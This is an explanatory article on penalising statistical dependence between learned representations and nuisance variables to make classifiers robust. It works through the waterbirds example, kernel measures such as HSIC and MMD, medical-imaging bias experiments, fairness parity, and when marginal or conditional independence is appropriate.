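# Penalising Dependence on Nuisance Variables to Make Learned Representations Robust

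## What a dependence penalty is and what it needs

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples, such as chest X-rays with diagnoses. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, which measures how badly the predictions match the labels. A dependence penalty is an extra term in the loss that grows with the statistical dependence between what the model computes from an input and a nuisance variable. A nuisance variable is a recorded property of the data that the predictions should not rely on. Without the penalty, a model will often rely on a nuisance variable that happens to predict the label in its training data, and then fail on data where that relationship changes. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) gives hospital-specific markers, image resolution and patient demographics as examples of nuisance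 variables. Each can correlate with a disease in one collection of scans without being a sign of it.

### Birds on water and on land

A model might, for example, have to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Let X be the photograph, Y the kind of bird (the label) and Z the background, water or land (the nuisance). Half the birds are waterbirds and half the backgrounds are water, but bird and background match in 90% of the training photographs. Makar, Packer and colleagues built almost exactly this data set in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2022) by combining cut-out gulls and warblers with water and land scenes.

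A neural network for this task has two parts. An encoder φ turns the photograph into a vector of numbers φ(X), called the representation, and a final layer h turns that vector into a prediction. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, picks φ and h to minimise the average prediction error on the training photographs. This objective does not distinguish features of the bird, such as its beak, from features of the background, such as waves.

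A model could look only at the background and answer "waterbird" whenever there is water. The table shows how many times such a model gives each answer on 1,000 training photographs and on 1,000 photographs from another place, where the link between bird and background is reversed.

| Photograph | Training | Link reversed | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 450 | 50 | right |
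| Waterbird on land | 50 | 450 | wrong |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 450 | wrong |
| Landbird on land | 450 | 50 | right |

The model scores 90% in training and 10% after the reversal, although neither the model nor the look of the birds has changed.

Whether ordinary training would choose such a model depends on the alternative. Suppose the photographs are blurry, and the bird's shape gives the right answer 85% of the time on either background. The background is then the more accurate cue, at 90%. Combining the cues does not help, because they disagree in 220 of the 1,000 training photographs and the background is right in 135 of those. The most accurate rule on the training data is therefore to follow the background every time.

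*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) reports an experiment with this structure, using handwritten digits in place of birds and red or green ink in place of backgrounds. The digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way was 87.4% accurate on the training sets and 17.1% accurate on the test set. The same kind of network was about 73% accurate on both when the images were grey. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In this version, the ordinary predictor is wrong exactly 90% of the time once the link between colour and label is reversed.

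Makar and colleagues point out that networks can use the background even when the object in front would suffice for the best possible accuracy. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), Roder and Schweighofer attribute this partly to backgrounds having simple features and filling much of the image. They tested several methods on Waterbirds, the standard benchmark for this problem. Its training set is more lopsided than the running example, with 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background, compared with half in the test set (*Just Train Twice*, 2021). Ordinary training of a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, gave 93.6% accuracy overall but 74.9% in the worst of the four bird-and-background groups. Qwen3-VL (2025), a newer and larger vision-language model, got 70.6% in its worst group with no training on the benchmark and a prompt to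 ignore the background. That figure is weaker evidence about backgrounds, since a model that never saw these labels may do poorly on one group for other reasons.

The move from the training photographs to the reversed ones is a distribution shift, meaning that the test data follow a different probability distribution from the training data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines the relevant kind of shift by splitting the input into core features, whose distribution given the label stays the same from training to test, and spurious features, whose distribution given the label changes. The bird's shape is a core feature and the water is a spurious one. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) describes the same shift as a change in the proportions of the groups, which the two columns of counts in the table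 show. A spurious correlation is an association between label and nuisance that holds in the training data but may change when the model is used.

### What independence means

The remedy is to make φ(X) independent of Z. This is a strong condition because it requires the representation to have the same distribution on water as on land, so that nobody could guess the background from it better than by chance.

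Being uncorrelated is a weaker condition than being independent. For example, a one-number representation could equal 0 for every photograph on land, and +1 or −1 with equal chance for every photograph on water. Its average is 0 on both backgrounds, so its correlation with the background is zero, but checking whether the number is 0 reveals the background. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes this point about penalties on covariance, which leave nonlinear dependence in place. This limitation is the main reason for using kernel measures. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two data points, and with a suitable kernel, a fairly simple formula detects nonlinear dependence too.

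The second choice is between marginal and conditional independence. Marginal independence, φ(X) ⊥ Z, compares all photographs on water with all photographs on land. Conditional independence, φ(X) ⊥ Z | Y, makes this comparison separately among waterbirds and among landbirds. Neither implies the other. A representation that perfectly records the kind of bird, and only that, satisfies the conditional version because it is constant within each kind. It fails the marginal version on the training data because its value is "waterbird" for 90% of the photographs on water and 10% of those on land. Conversely, a representation that records only whether bird and background match is marginally independent of Z, because its value is "match" for 90% of the photographs on either background. It fails the conditional version because, among waterbirds, it determines the background. *Counterfactual Invariance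 to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) showed that which version suits a problem depends on how the data arose.

### The training objective

With a dependence measure D that is zero under independence and positive otherwise, training minimises

average of ℓ(h(φ(X)), Y) + λ · D(φ(X), Z)

over φ and h. Here ℓ is the prediction error on one photograph and λ ≥ 0 is the penalty's weight. For conditional independence, D measures the dependence within each label instead. Setting λ = 0 gives back ordinary training.

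A toy calculation shows the effect of the weight λ. Here D is the gap between the two backgrounds, among birds of one kind, in how often the representation takes the value "waterbird". The model that uses the background has an error of 0.10 and a gap of 1, so its total is 0.10 + λ. The model that uses the blurry shape has an error of 0.15 and a gap of 0, so its total is 0.15. If these are the only two candidates, the shape model has the lower total once λ exceeds 0.05. A real network has a continuum of candidates, including some that satisfy any dependence penalty trivially. For example, a representation that is the same for every photograph is independent of everything, so only the error term keeps training away from it.

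Papers differ in what they apply D to. Makar and colleagues penalise the difference between the distributions of φ(X) on the two backgrounds, measured by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a kernel distance between probability distributions. Veitch and colleagues apply the MMD to the model's output. Müller and Berens split the representation in two, train one part to predict the disease and the other to predict the confounder, and penalise dependence between the parts. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) lists among current penalties both MMD on representations and the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of dependence, on predictions. Penalising the representation is stricter, because if φ(X) is independent of Z, so is anything a final layer computes from it. A prediction can be independent of Z even when the representation still carries the background.

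Training works through the data in small batches, of 64 photographs say. For each batch, the program

1. runs the encoder on the 64 photographs and averages the prediction error, as in ordinary training;
2. scores the similarity of every pair of representations, which fills a 64-by-64 table;
3. fills a second table of the same size with the similarity of every pair of backgrounds (1 for the same background, 0 for different ones);
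4. combines the two tables into a single number, which for HSIC is large when photographs with similar representations also tend to share a background;
5. multiplies that number by λ, adds it to the prediction error, and adjusts φ and h to lower the sum.

Prediction error can be computed for each photograph separately, but the penalty has to be computed over a batch, because dependence describes how several cases vary together. With MMD, the program doesn't need the second table, because it compares similarities within each background with similarities between the two backgrounds.

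### Where the idea came from

Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced HSIC in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* to measure dependence from a sample. They described their estimate as simpler than any other kernel dependence test, with no regularisation setting to choose, and proved that it converges quickly to a well-defined population value.

Four years later Mooij, Janzing and colleagues (2009), in *Regression by dependence minimization and its application to causal inference*, fitted curves by minimising the measure. They made the residuals, the errors left over after the fit, as independent of the input as possible, instead of making the squared errors small. On 300 points from a parabola with skewed noise, a test accepted the residuals of their fit as independent of the input (p = 0.55) and rejected those of least squares (p = 0.001), but their optimisation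 was not guaranteed to find the best solution. They also remarked that their loss, unlike the usual ones, is not a sum over data points. The unwanted dependence in this work was between the input and the model's own errors, and no nuisance variable was involved.

Lopez, Regier and colleagues (2018), in *Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, brought HSIC into neural networks to remove nuisance factors. Their network was a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input into a short vector and learns to reconstruct the input from it. They subtracted λ times an HSIC term, estimated on each batch, from the quantity that training maximises. One test used photographs of 38 people's faces, with the light's direction as the nuisance. The model identified the person 75% of the time with or without the penalty. They also used a linear regression to predict the light's direction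 from the representation, and the penalty raised its average error from about 3 degrees to 28.

Much of the nuisance information remained. A simple classifier could still identify the lighting group, one of five, for 71% of the faces, down from 90%. In a second test, on gene activity in 12,039 blood cells, a linear regression could still explain 17.6% of the variation in technical quality measures, down from 19.5%. The model's ranking of genes did, however, agree better with independent laboratory results.

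Lopez and colleagues also proved that an earlier MMD penalty, from the 2016 variational fair autoencoder, is a special case of their HSIC penalty. When the nuisance takes a few separate values, HSIC with a same-or-different kernel is a weighted sum of MMDs between pairs of those values. HSIC can also handle a continuous nuisance such as an angle directly, whereas MMD requires dividing the angles into groups first. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the HSIC penalty to supervised classifiers.

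### What the method requires

The training data must record Z, because the second table in each batch comes from it. Often this record is metadata that already exists, such as the hospital a scan came from. A proxy can also work. For example, Veitch and colleagues suggest using a product review's star rating as a proxy for its sentiment. Where no record exists, someone has to make one, which *ShortcutProbe* (2025) calls a barrier in practice because it takes domain knowledge and laborious annotation.

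Z is needed only during training, when the penalty shapes φ. The finished model takes only a photograph as input. This is useful when the nuisance is an attribute, such as a patient's sex, that a hospital may not want to supply with each scan. *KINDER* (2026), a kernel method that removes the nuisance with a separate cleaning step, also uses the protected labels to fit that step and then applies it without them.

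The training data also need exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background. If every waterbird were on water and every landbird on land, Y and Z would be the same variable in the data. A representation independent of the background could then carry no information about the kind of bird, and there would be no second background to compare within either kind. Makar and colleagues therefore assume that every combination of bird and background occurs. Roder and Schweighofer trained on Waterbirds with and without the exceptions, using ordinary training and CORAL, an older penalty that matches the covariances of the features across backgrounds. With the exceptions, accuracy in the worst group was 74.9% for ordinary training and 78.4% for CORAL. Without them, it fell to 33.4% for ordinary training and 22.0% for CORAL.

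Finally, someone has to decide that Z is a nuisance, because no calculation on the training data can settle this. Veitch and colleagues informally define a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that an analyst thinks shouldn't matter. They leave the analyst to decide, for example, whether a film's genre is fair evidence about a reviewer's opinion. Makar and colleagues suggest finding candidates with tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, but they also leave the choice to judgement about the problem. In the bird example, the background may be good evidence if the camera will only ever watch one lake, since ducks do spend their time on water.

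## Deciding whether the nuisance should be removed

For the camera that will only ever watch one lake, ignoring the background lowers accuracy and has no benefit. In the bird example, the blurry shape gives the right answer 85% of the time, so ignoring the background improves accuracy if fewer than 85% of the photographs the model is used on have a matching background. On new photographs like the training ones, it lowers accuracy by five percentage points.

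### Why removal cannot help on data like the training data

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) made a general argument of this kind in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They studied fair representation learning, in which methods make a representation independent of a protected attribute such as sex or race. Their proof doesn't require the attribute to be protected, so it also applies to nuisance variables such as background and hospital.

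They divide the input into X_C, the features that the condition causes, and X_Z, the features that the nuisance causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, X_C might be the lesion and X_Z the pigmentation of the surrounding skin. The label Y records the condition, perhaps with errors. They call data unbiased if Y ⊥ X_Z | X_C, meaning that someone who knows X_C learns nothing more about the label from X_Z. The bird training data are biased in this sense, because a blurry shape is more likely to be a waterbird if there is water around it.

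Let φ₀ be the encoder that ordinary training finds and φ₁ an encoder whose representation is exactly independent of Z. The argument uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B and is zero only when the two are independent. Jones and colleagues want two things from φ₁:

- Effectiveness: on the training data, I(Z; φ₀(X)) > I(Z; φ₁(X)) = 0. The method removes information about the nuisance that ordinary training would have kept.
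- Harmlessness: on the test data, I(Y; φ₁(X)) = I(Y; X_C, X_Z). The representation keeps everything that the input reveals about the label.

The proof that both cannot hold on a single distribution has five steps.

1. φ₁(X) can depend only on X_C. The features in X_Z carry information about Z by definition, so a representation that used them would carry it too.
2. φ₀(X) is independent of Z exactly when the training data are unbiased. Ordinary training keeps the features that help to predict Y and ignores the rest, so it uses X_Z only if X_Z adds something to X_C.
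3. Effectiveness therefore requires biased training data. With unbiased data there is nothing to remove.
4. Harmlessness requires unbiased test data. The information in the whole input is I(Y; X_C) + I(Y; X_Z | X_C). Since φ₁(X) is computed from X_C alone, it can hold at most the first term. It matches the total only if the second term is zero, which is the definition of unbiased data.
5. If training and test data share a distribution, that distribution would have to be both biased and unbiased.

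Step 2 assumes that ordinary training finds exactly the features it needs, which is an idealisation for unlimited data. Makar and colleagues observed that networks use the background even when the object would suffice, which suggests that real training can depart from this ideal. Jones and colleagues accept that this might happen when a model has too little training or too little data, and that removing the nuisance could then help even on unbiased data by reducing overfitting, much as other constraints do. They doubt that this matters for large networks trained to convergence on large data sets. The proof makes no assumption about the network's architecture and does not quantify the loss of accuracy.

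Step 1 needs the further assumption that φ₁ makes no use of X_Z at all, which is a stronger condition than independence. The representation that records only whether bird and background match uses the background, yet is marginally independent of it. Similarly, suppose a disease is equally common in both sexes but darkens a patch of the scan in men and lightens it in women. An encoder could use the patient's sex and the patch to work out whether the disease is present, and output only that. Its representation would be independent of sex and would lose nothing, even though the data are biased. An ordinary encoder might instead output the patch and the sex separately, in which case the independent one would be both effective and harmless.

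The conclusion holds without step 1 in the most familiar case, where label and nuisance are associated and the nuisance is plainly visible in the input. Suppose φ(X) is independent of Z and keeps all the information the input contains about Y. Since Z is visible in the input, it adds no information about Y once φ(X) is known. Because φ(X) is itself independent of Z, Y must also be independent of Z, which contradicts the assumption that they are associated. With enough data, the constraint also cannot lower the error on the training distribution, because any encoder that satisfies it was already available to ordinary training.

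This is consistent with four earlier benchmarks that Jones and colleagues cite, published from 2021 to 2023 and led by Pfohl, Zhang, Zietlow and Zong. They tested such methods on data distributed like the training data and found no consistent improvement over ordinary training. Jones and colleagues also ran their own test on randomly split medical images. For every data set and attribute they tried, removing the attribute lowered accuracy or left it about the same in both groups of patients.

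### Where the link comes from

If the link between nuisance and label may change, the next question is why it exists. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) distinguish three sources of bias, which arise when groups differ in how a condition looks (presentation), how common it is (prevalence) or how it is labelled (annotation). For each source, they give two medical examples, one where a model should not use the link and one where it should.

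| Source of bias | A link to remove | A link to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs |
| Prevalence | Unequal access to dermatology clinics makes a skin disease look more common in one racial group | Age is a risk factor for Alzheimer's disease |
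| Annotation | A language model extracts labels from radiology reports and makes more errors in one language | Doctors consider a patient's age when diagnosing osteoporosis |

Within each row, the two cases can produce the same data, so the decision requires knowledge of medicine and of how the hospital collected the data. *No Fair Lunch* suggests imagining an unbiased setting in which the model might be used and asking whether the link would remain. Unequal access to a clinic would disappear in that setting, but the effect of age on Alzheimer's disease would remain.

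When the link between the nuisance variable and the label should stay, ordinary training is usually the right choice. Removing age from a model that reads brain scans would discard a real risk factor. If the scan does not show age clearly, giving the model the patient's age as an extra input may even help.

Real data can mix these sources. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), which uses a similar scheme, has a separate category for data in which groups differ in both prevalence and presentation.

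### Experiments with each kind of bias

The proof leaves open whether removal helps when the bias disappears at test time. To find out, Jones and colleagues added bias to five medical image datasets and tested the resulting models on unaltered images. Each dataset had a yes-or-no disease label and one to three attributes that divided the patients into two groups, giving eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. The researchers altered the data of only half of the ill patients in one group, which was women, patients aged 60 or over, non-white patients or people with darker skin, depending on the attribute. They blurred these patients' images to create a presentation bias, deleted them to create a prevalence bias, or relabelled them as healthy to create an annotation bias.

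They removed the attribute by adversarial training, in which a second network tries to predict the group from the representation and the encoder learns to prevent it. One version aimed for marginal independence across all patients, and another for independence conditional on the disease label. Neither used HSIC or MMD, so the experiments are indirect evidence about kernel penalties, which have the same goal. They trained 660 models using these two methods and ordinary training, with five random seeds for each setting. All the models were ResNet-18s, which are small image networks by 2024 standards.

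Adversarial training beat ordinary training only when the bias was blur and the images made the group easy to recognise. The gains were at most a few percentage points, and they were in the group with blurred images. When the bias came from deleting or relabelling patients, adversarial training helped little, and in the worst combinations it lowered performance by tens of points. The conditional version showed the same trends.

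Blur may be an especially favourable case for removing the nuisance. In the altered training data, the added blur appeared only in ill members of the second group, so it was a cue to both disease and group. Training the encoder to hide the group therefore favours discarding the blur, which is missing from the test images. A disease that develops differently in two groups would be harder to separate from the group.

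The other factor was how easily a network could recognise the group, which the researchers call subgroup separability. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) lists it for all eleven combinations, as the AUCs of networks trained to predict the group. An AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

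| Images | Sex | Age | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, retina | 0.642 | 0.812 | – |
| HAM10000, skin | 0.723 | 0.803 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin | – | – | 0.891 |
| CheXpert, chest X-ray | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC, chest X-ray | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

Averaged over the three kinds of bias, adversarial training did better relative to ordinary training as the AUC rose. The rank correlation was 0.60 in the unaltered group (p = 0.01) and 0.56 in the altered one (p = 0.02). When the AUC was low, removing the nuisance substantially reduced accuracy in both groups.

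One reason is that a model cannot easily rely on a group it cannot recognise. The probability of disease given an image x is

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(y | x, z) · p(z | x),

where the sum runs over the groups. If the image reveals the group, p(z | x) is close to 1 for the right group, and the model can learn a separate rule for each, including whatever is wrong with one group's data. If the image reveals nothing, every patient gets the same weighted mixture of the rules. Jones and Glocker describe a test of this, in which researchers relabelled 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy and trained models in the ordinary way. Below an AUC of 0.9, accuracy on correctly labelled test data did not fall significantly in any combination. Above it, accuracy fell increasingly for the mislabelled group. With low separability there was thus little damage to repair.

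Removal may also do more harm when separability is low. Jones and colleagues suggest that, in this case, the features that weakly indicate the group are often the same ones that indicate the disease, so the encoder loses information about both. They did not test this explanation directly.

These results partly reverse what *No Fair Lunch* had expected. It proposed that removing the attribute might suit prevalence biases, where adversarial methods had looked promising on benchmarks, and considered presentation biases the harder problem. The later experiments found the benefit under presentation bias instead. However, they tested the question in only one way. The researchers treated the original collections as unbiased, which real collections seldom are, and they note that artificial bias may not behave like real bias. A test using real bias would need biased training data and unbiased test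 data from the same problem, but anyone with the unbiased data could simply train on them. Jones and Glocker's 2025 summary draws the same conclusions as the original paper.

### When the nuisance affects useful features

Removing the nuisance can make predictions worse even when its link to the label is certain to change. The nuisance may influence a part of the input that predicts the label in every environment, and removing the nuisance then removes that part too.

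Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting whether shoppers will find a product review helpful (Y) without relying on whether the review is positive (Z). Some of the association between the two may come from the type of product. Buyers of books might write more positive reviews and also click "helpful" more often, and a model that learned this pattern would fail on reviews of shoes. But sentiment may also affect the label through the text, because an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, and detail is helpful for any product.

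They call an association purely spurious if Y ⊥ X | X_⊥, Z, where X_⊥ is the part of the input that the nuisance does not influence. This means that once you know X_⊥ and the nuisance Z, the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. The helpfulness example fails this condition because of the detail in the text. The artificial bird photographs should satisfy it, since pasting a cut-out bird onto water does not change the bird.

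In natural photographs of birds, the background may affect which features identify the bird. A duck on water usually swims, while a warbler near water perches on a reed. Suppose that posture always identifies the bird on water but is useless on land, that shape is right 85% of the time on both, and that half the photographs are on water. A model that uses posture on water and shape on land is right 92.5% of the time. A model whose prediction would stay the same if the bird's background changed cannot use posture, so it is right only 85% of the time. The better model also violates conditional independence, because it recognises all the waterbirds on water but only 85% of those on land. A strong enough penalty would therefore push training away from the better model and lower accuracy by 7.5 percentage points, however often bird and background match.

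Veitch and colleagues proved a matching result about worst-case error. They considered all distributions that share the same causal relationships and label frequencies and differ only in the non-causal link between label and nuisance. If the association is purely spurious and every value of the nuisance occurs with at least two labels, the best predictor that ignores the nuisance also has the lowest worst-case error over these distributions. The result needs some further conditions when the input causes the label. If the association is not purely spurious, this predictor may not have the lowest worst-case error, because it leaves out information that would have helped in all of the distributions.

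### Protected attributes and parity

So far, the reason for removing Z has been to improve accuracy. When Z is a protected attribute, some people want equality between groups for its own sake and accept lower accuracy to get it. Researchers originally developed fair representation learning for this purpose. If a model's representation is marginally independent of sex, the model gives positive predictions to the same share of men and women, which is called statistical parity or demographic parity.

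Parity forces errors whenever the true rates differ. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease, and the groups are the same size. A perfect test would flag 30% and 10%, which violates parity. If the test has to flag 20% of each group, it misses at least a third of the ill patients in the first and wrongly flags at least 10% of the second. Flagging 10% or 30% of both groups instead changes which patients get the wrong result, but in each case at least 10% of all patients do. In the bird example, where the rates differ far more between backgrounds, the minimum error is 40%.

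Whether that is too much depends partly on how reliable the labels are. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends statistical parity where a flawed or biased measurement produced the labels, and where regulations impose a standard. A decision that counts as an error against a biased label may be correct. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) argues that parity can be justified as a form of affirmative action even when the underlying rates differ. It also concedes that forcing parity on a classifier with too little information can treat people unfairly.

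*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) argues that parity is not enough for fairness. Suppose the most talented students in one community go into engineering and those in another go into finance. An employer unaware of this could hire people with a finance background at equal rates from both communities and still pass over the most talented members of the first community. Parity between whole groups also doesn't guarantee parity for smaller groups within them.

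Another objection is that parity can come from making some or all groups worse off without benefiting anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can reclassify some borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when there are too many false alarms to continue, they can still close it by reclassifying borderline white patients as low risk, but this only leaves more white patients' cancers undetected.

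The second step follows because developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the parity measure. Changing the doubtful cases in both groups reduces accuracy less than changing confident cases in one. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and in both the gap narrowed partly because the better-off group did worse. They also cite a 2022 finding by Zietlow and colleagues that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap in recall (the share of true cases found) but lowered average recall in every group.

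This last pattern is more relevant to dependence penalties. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that if a classifier cannot infer group membership, equalising the groups may not benefit even the disadvantaged one. A representation independent of Z puts the classifier in this position. It has no information about who is a woman, so it cannot make a targeted correction for women.

Not everyone regards levelling down as wrong. Strict egalitarians value equality in itself, so they consider a more equal outcome better in at least that respect, even if nobody gains from it. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that some work on fair machine learning has explicitly defended equal error rates on this basis. They reject this justification for most uses of machine learning but allow exceptions. One is when some people have an unjustified advantage in getting a scarce resource, such as college athletics funding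 that has long favoured men. Another is protest, as when a county in Oregon suspended all marriage licences while the state's marriage law was in dispute, so that same-sex and other couples would be treated alike. The gay and lesbian community understood this as support.

Cancer detection fits neither exception, since finding a tumour in one patient does not use up the chance to find one in another. Here, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum level of performance in every group rather than limiting the gap between groups. Their argument seems right for diagnosis, where a missed case does clear harm regardless of how other groups fare. It is weaker where a model hands out a fixed number of places or loans, because giving one to someone means denying it to someone else.

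### Questions to answer before adding a penalty

*No Fair Lunch* proposes three steps: identify how the bias arose, decide whether a model may use it, and only then choose a method. Combining these steps with the later results gives the following questions to answer before choosing a penalty.

1. Will the link between nuisance and label be different where the model is used? If not, and accuracy is the goal, use ordinary training.
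2. Do the groups differ in how the condition looks, how common it is or how people label it? If the labels are at fault, consistent relabelling comes first, because the same errors would also make the test results unreliable. If one group has too few cases, more data or rebalancing may be enough.
3. Can a network predict the nuisance from the input? This takes one extra training run to check. In the medical experiments, removal did not help where the answer was "not very well", and often did harm.
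4. Does the nuisance change anything in the input that would predict the label everywhere? If it does, a penalty will tend to remove that too, and a low value of λ, or no penalty, may be better.
5. Is the goal accuracy or parity? If it is parity, decide in advance how much accuracy each group may lose, and report the results for each group as well as the gap between them.

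## Choosing between marginal and conditional independence

Removing a nuisance requires choosing between marginal independence, φ(X) ⊥ Z, and conditional independence, φ(X) ⊥ Z | Y. The wrong choice can rule out the model that the penalty was meant to produce.

### Why marginal independence rules out a perfect bird detector

In the bird example, 90% of the training photographs on water show waterbirds, compared with 10% of those on land. If φ(X) is marginally independent of the background, any predictor built on it must answer "waterbird" for the same share p of the photographs on each background. It is then wrong on at least |0.9 − p| of the photographs on water and at least |p − 0.1| of those on land. Half the photographs are on each background, so the overall error is at least

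½(|0.9 − p| + |p − 0.1|) ≥ ½ · 0.8 = 0.4.

Marginal independence thus rules out a perfect bird detector, which, as shown earlier, satisfies only conditional independence. It also rules out the model that relies on the blurry shape, for the same reason. That model predicts "waterbird" for 85% of waterbirds and 15% of landbirds on both backgrounds, so it predicts "waterbird" for 78% of the photographs on water and 22% of those on land.

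Under marginal independence, a predictor that ignores the background cannot reach even 40% error. Suppose it labels a share a of waterbirds and a share b of landbirds as "waterbird". It then gives that label to 0.9a + 0.1b of the images on water and 0.1a + 0.9b of those on land. Marginal independence requires these rates to be equal, so a = b, which means the predictor cannot tell the birds apart and its error is 50%. To reach 40%, a predictor has to use the background to make compensating errors, for example by misclassifying 40 of every 90 waterbirds on water and 40 of every 90 landbirds on land. A marginal penalty can therefore push a model towards using the background.

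The error caused by requiring marginal independence depends on how often bird and background match. If they match in 70% of photographs, the minimum error is 20%. If they match in 50%, they are independent and the minimum is zero, so reweighting the data to make them independent before applying a marginal penalty is a second way to avoid this error.

### Causal and anti-causal data

Marginal independence is the right requirement for some data. Veitch and colleagues showed that the choice between marginal and conditional independence depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

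In anti-causal data, the label causes the input. The kind of bird determines what the camera records, and a disease changes how an X-ray looks. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting a film review's star rating from its words, where the reviewer's opinion shapes the text. The film's genre is the nuisance variable. A model that relies on genre may change its prediction if someone replaces "Adam Sandler", who acts in comedies, with "Hugh Grant", who acts in romances.

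In causal data, the input causes the label. The example is again the helpfulness of product reviews, with sentiment as the nuisance. Shoppers read a review and then vote on whether it is helpful, so the text influences the label.

In either kind of data, the label and the nuisance can be associated without one causing the other. One possible reason is confounding, where a third factor influences both. For instance, fans of romantic comedies may give every film higher ratings than horror fans do. The other reason is selection, where the label and the nuisance both affect which cases enter the data set. Suppose a data set includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, the horror films in the data will have better ratings, even if the two genres are equally good overall.

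### Which independence an invariant predictor satisfies

Let X(z) be the input we would have seen if the nuisance had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. For example, its answer stays the same when the same bird is photographed against another background. Ordinary data never contain both versions of a case, so training cannot impose this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead worked out which independence every invariant predictor must satisfy, since ordinary data are enough to measure it.

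| Data | Source of the link between label and nuisance | Independence | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Confounding, selection or both | Conditional | None |
| Causal | Confounding only | Marginal | None |
| Causal | Selection only | Conditional | The link is purely spurious |

The proof uses the fact that an invariant predictor can use only X_⊥, the part of the input that the nuisance Z does not influence. Any independence between X_⊥ and Z therefore also holds between the prediction and Z.

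In the bird photographs, X_⊥ is the bird. A water background makes a waterbird, and therefore webbed feet, more likely, so X_⊥ and the background are dependent. Among waterbirds, the background gives no further information about the feet, so conditional independence holds.

When the data are causal and confounded, the penalty should enforce marginal independence instead. Suppose half of a shop's reviews are of books and half are of shoes, and half of each are clearly written. All the book reviews are positive and all the shoe reviews are negative. A review has a 10% chance of being labelled "helpful", plus 40 percentage points if it is clear and 40 more if it is about a book, because book buyers vote more generously. A predictor that uses only clarity predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so it satisfies marginal independence. But among the reviews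 labelled helpful, 64% of the positive ones and 83% of the negative ones are clear, because negative reviews don't benefit from book buyers' generosity and depend more on clarity to earn the label. A conditional penalty would treat this difference as dependence on sentiment and push the model away from using clarity, which is a legitimate cue.

With selection only, fixing the label removes the link between X_⊥ and the nuisance, so the conditional version applies again. This fails if sentiment also affects the label through the text, for example because enthusiastic reviews contain more detail. A negative review that was helpful without that extra detail probably had some other merit, which recreates the problem in the shop example. The theorem therefore requires the link to be purely spurious in the selection-only case. It gives no independence requirement for causal data with both confounding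 and selection. In every case, the independence is necessary for invariance but not sufficient.

Marginal independence is the wrong choice when the useful features almost determine the label and the label is associated with the nuisance. Those features must then be associated with the nuisance too, so a marginal penalty would remove part of what identifies the label. Marginal independence suits only data where the nuisance is associated only with the part of the label that the useful features don't explain, such as the generosity of book buyers.

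Even there, it can remove too much. A word like "chapter" shows that a review is about a book. Sentiment does not cause the word to appear, so an invariant predictor could use it, but in the shop example the word occurs only in positive reviews. Veitch and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their procedure discards more information than necessary when X_⊥ and the nuisance share a common cause, as in this example.

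### When the best invariant predictor stays the best

A second theorem concerns accuracy on new data. Like the worst-case result described earlier, it assumes that label frequencies stay the same and only the non-causal link changes, here through the confounder's distribution or the way cases were selected. The theorem then gives conditions under which the invariant predictor with the lowest expected error in training also has the lowest expected error of any invariant predictor on the new data. It holds for squared error and cross-entropy, a standard loss for classifiers, if one of these conditions is true:

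- The data are anti-causal.
- The data are causal, the link comes from selection only, and it is purely spurious.
- The data are causal, the link comes from confounding only, it is purely spurious, and the effects of X_⊥ and the confounder on the label add up.

For anti-causal data, the best invariant predictor is the expected label given X_⊥. By Bayes' rule, this depends only on how X_⊥ is distributed within each label and on how common each label is. Neither changes, so the predictor doesn't change.

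The assumption about label frequencies is restrictive. When half the birds are waterbirds, a bird with a waterbird's blurry shape has an 85% chance of being one. If only 10% of the birds at a new site are waterbirds, that chance falls to 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.135), or 39%, and the most accurate rule based on shape is to answer "landbird" every time.

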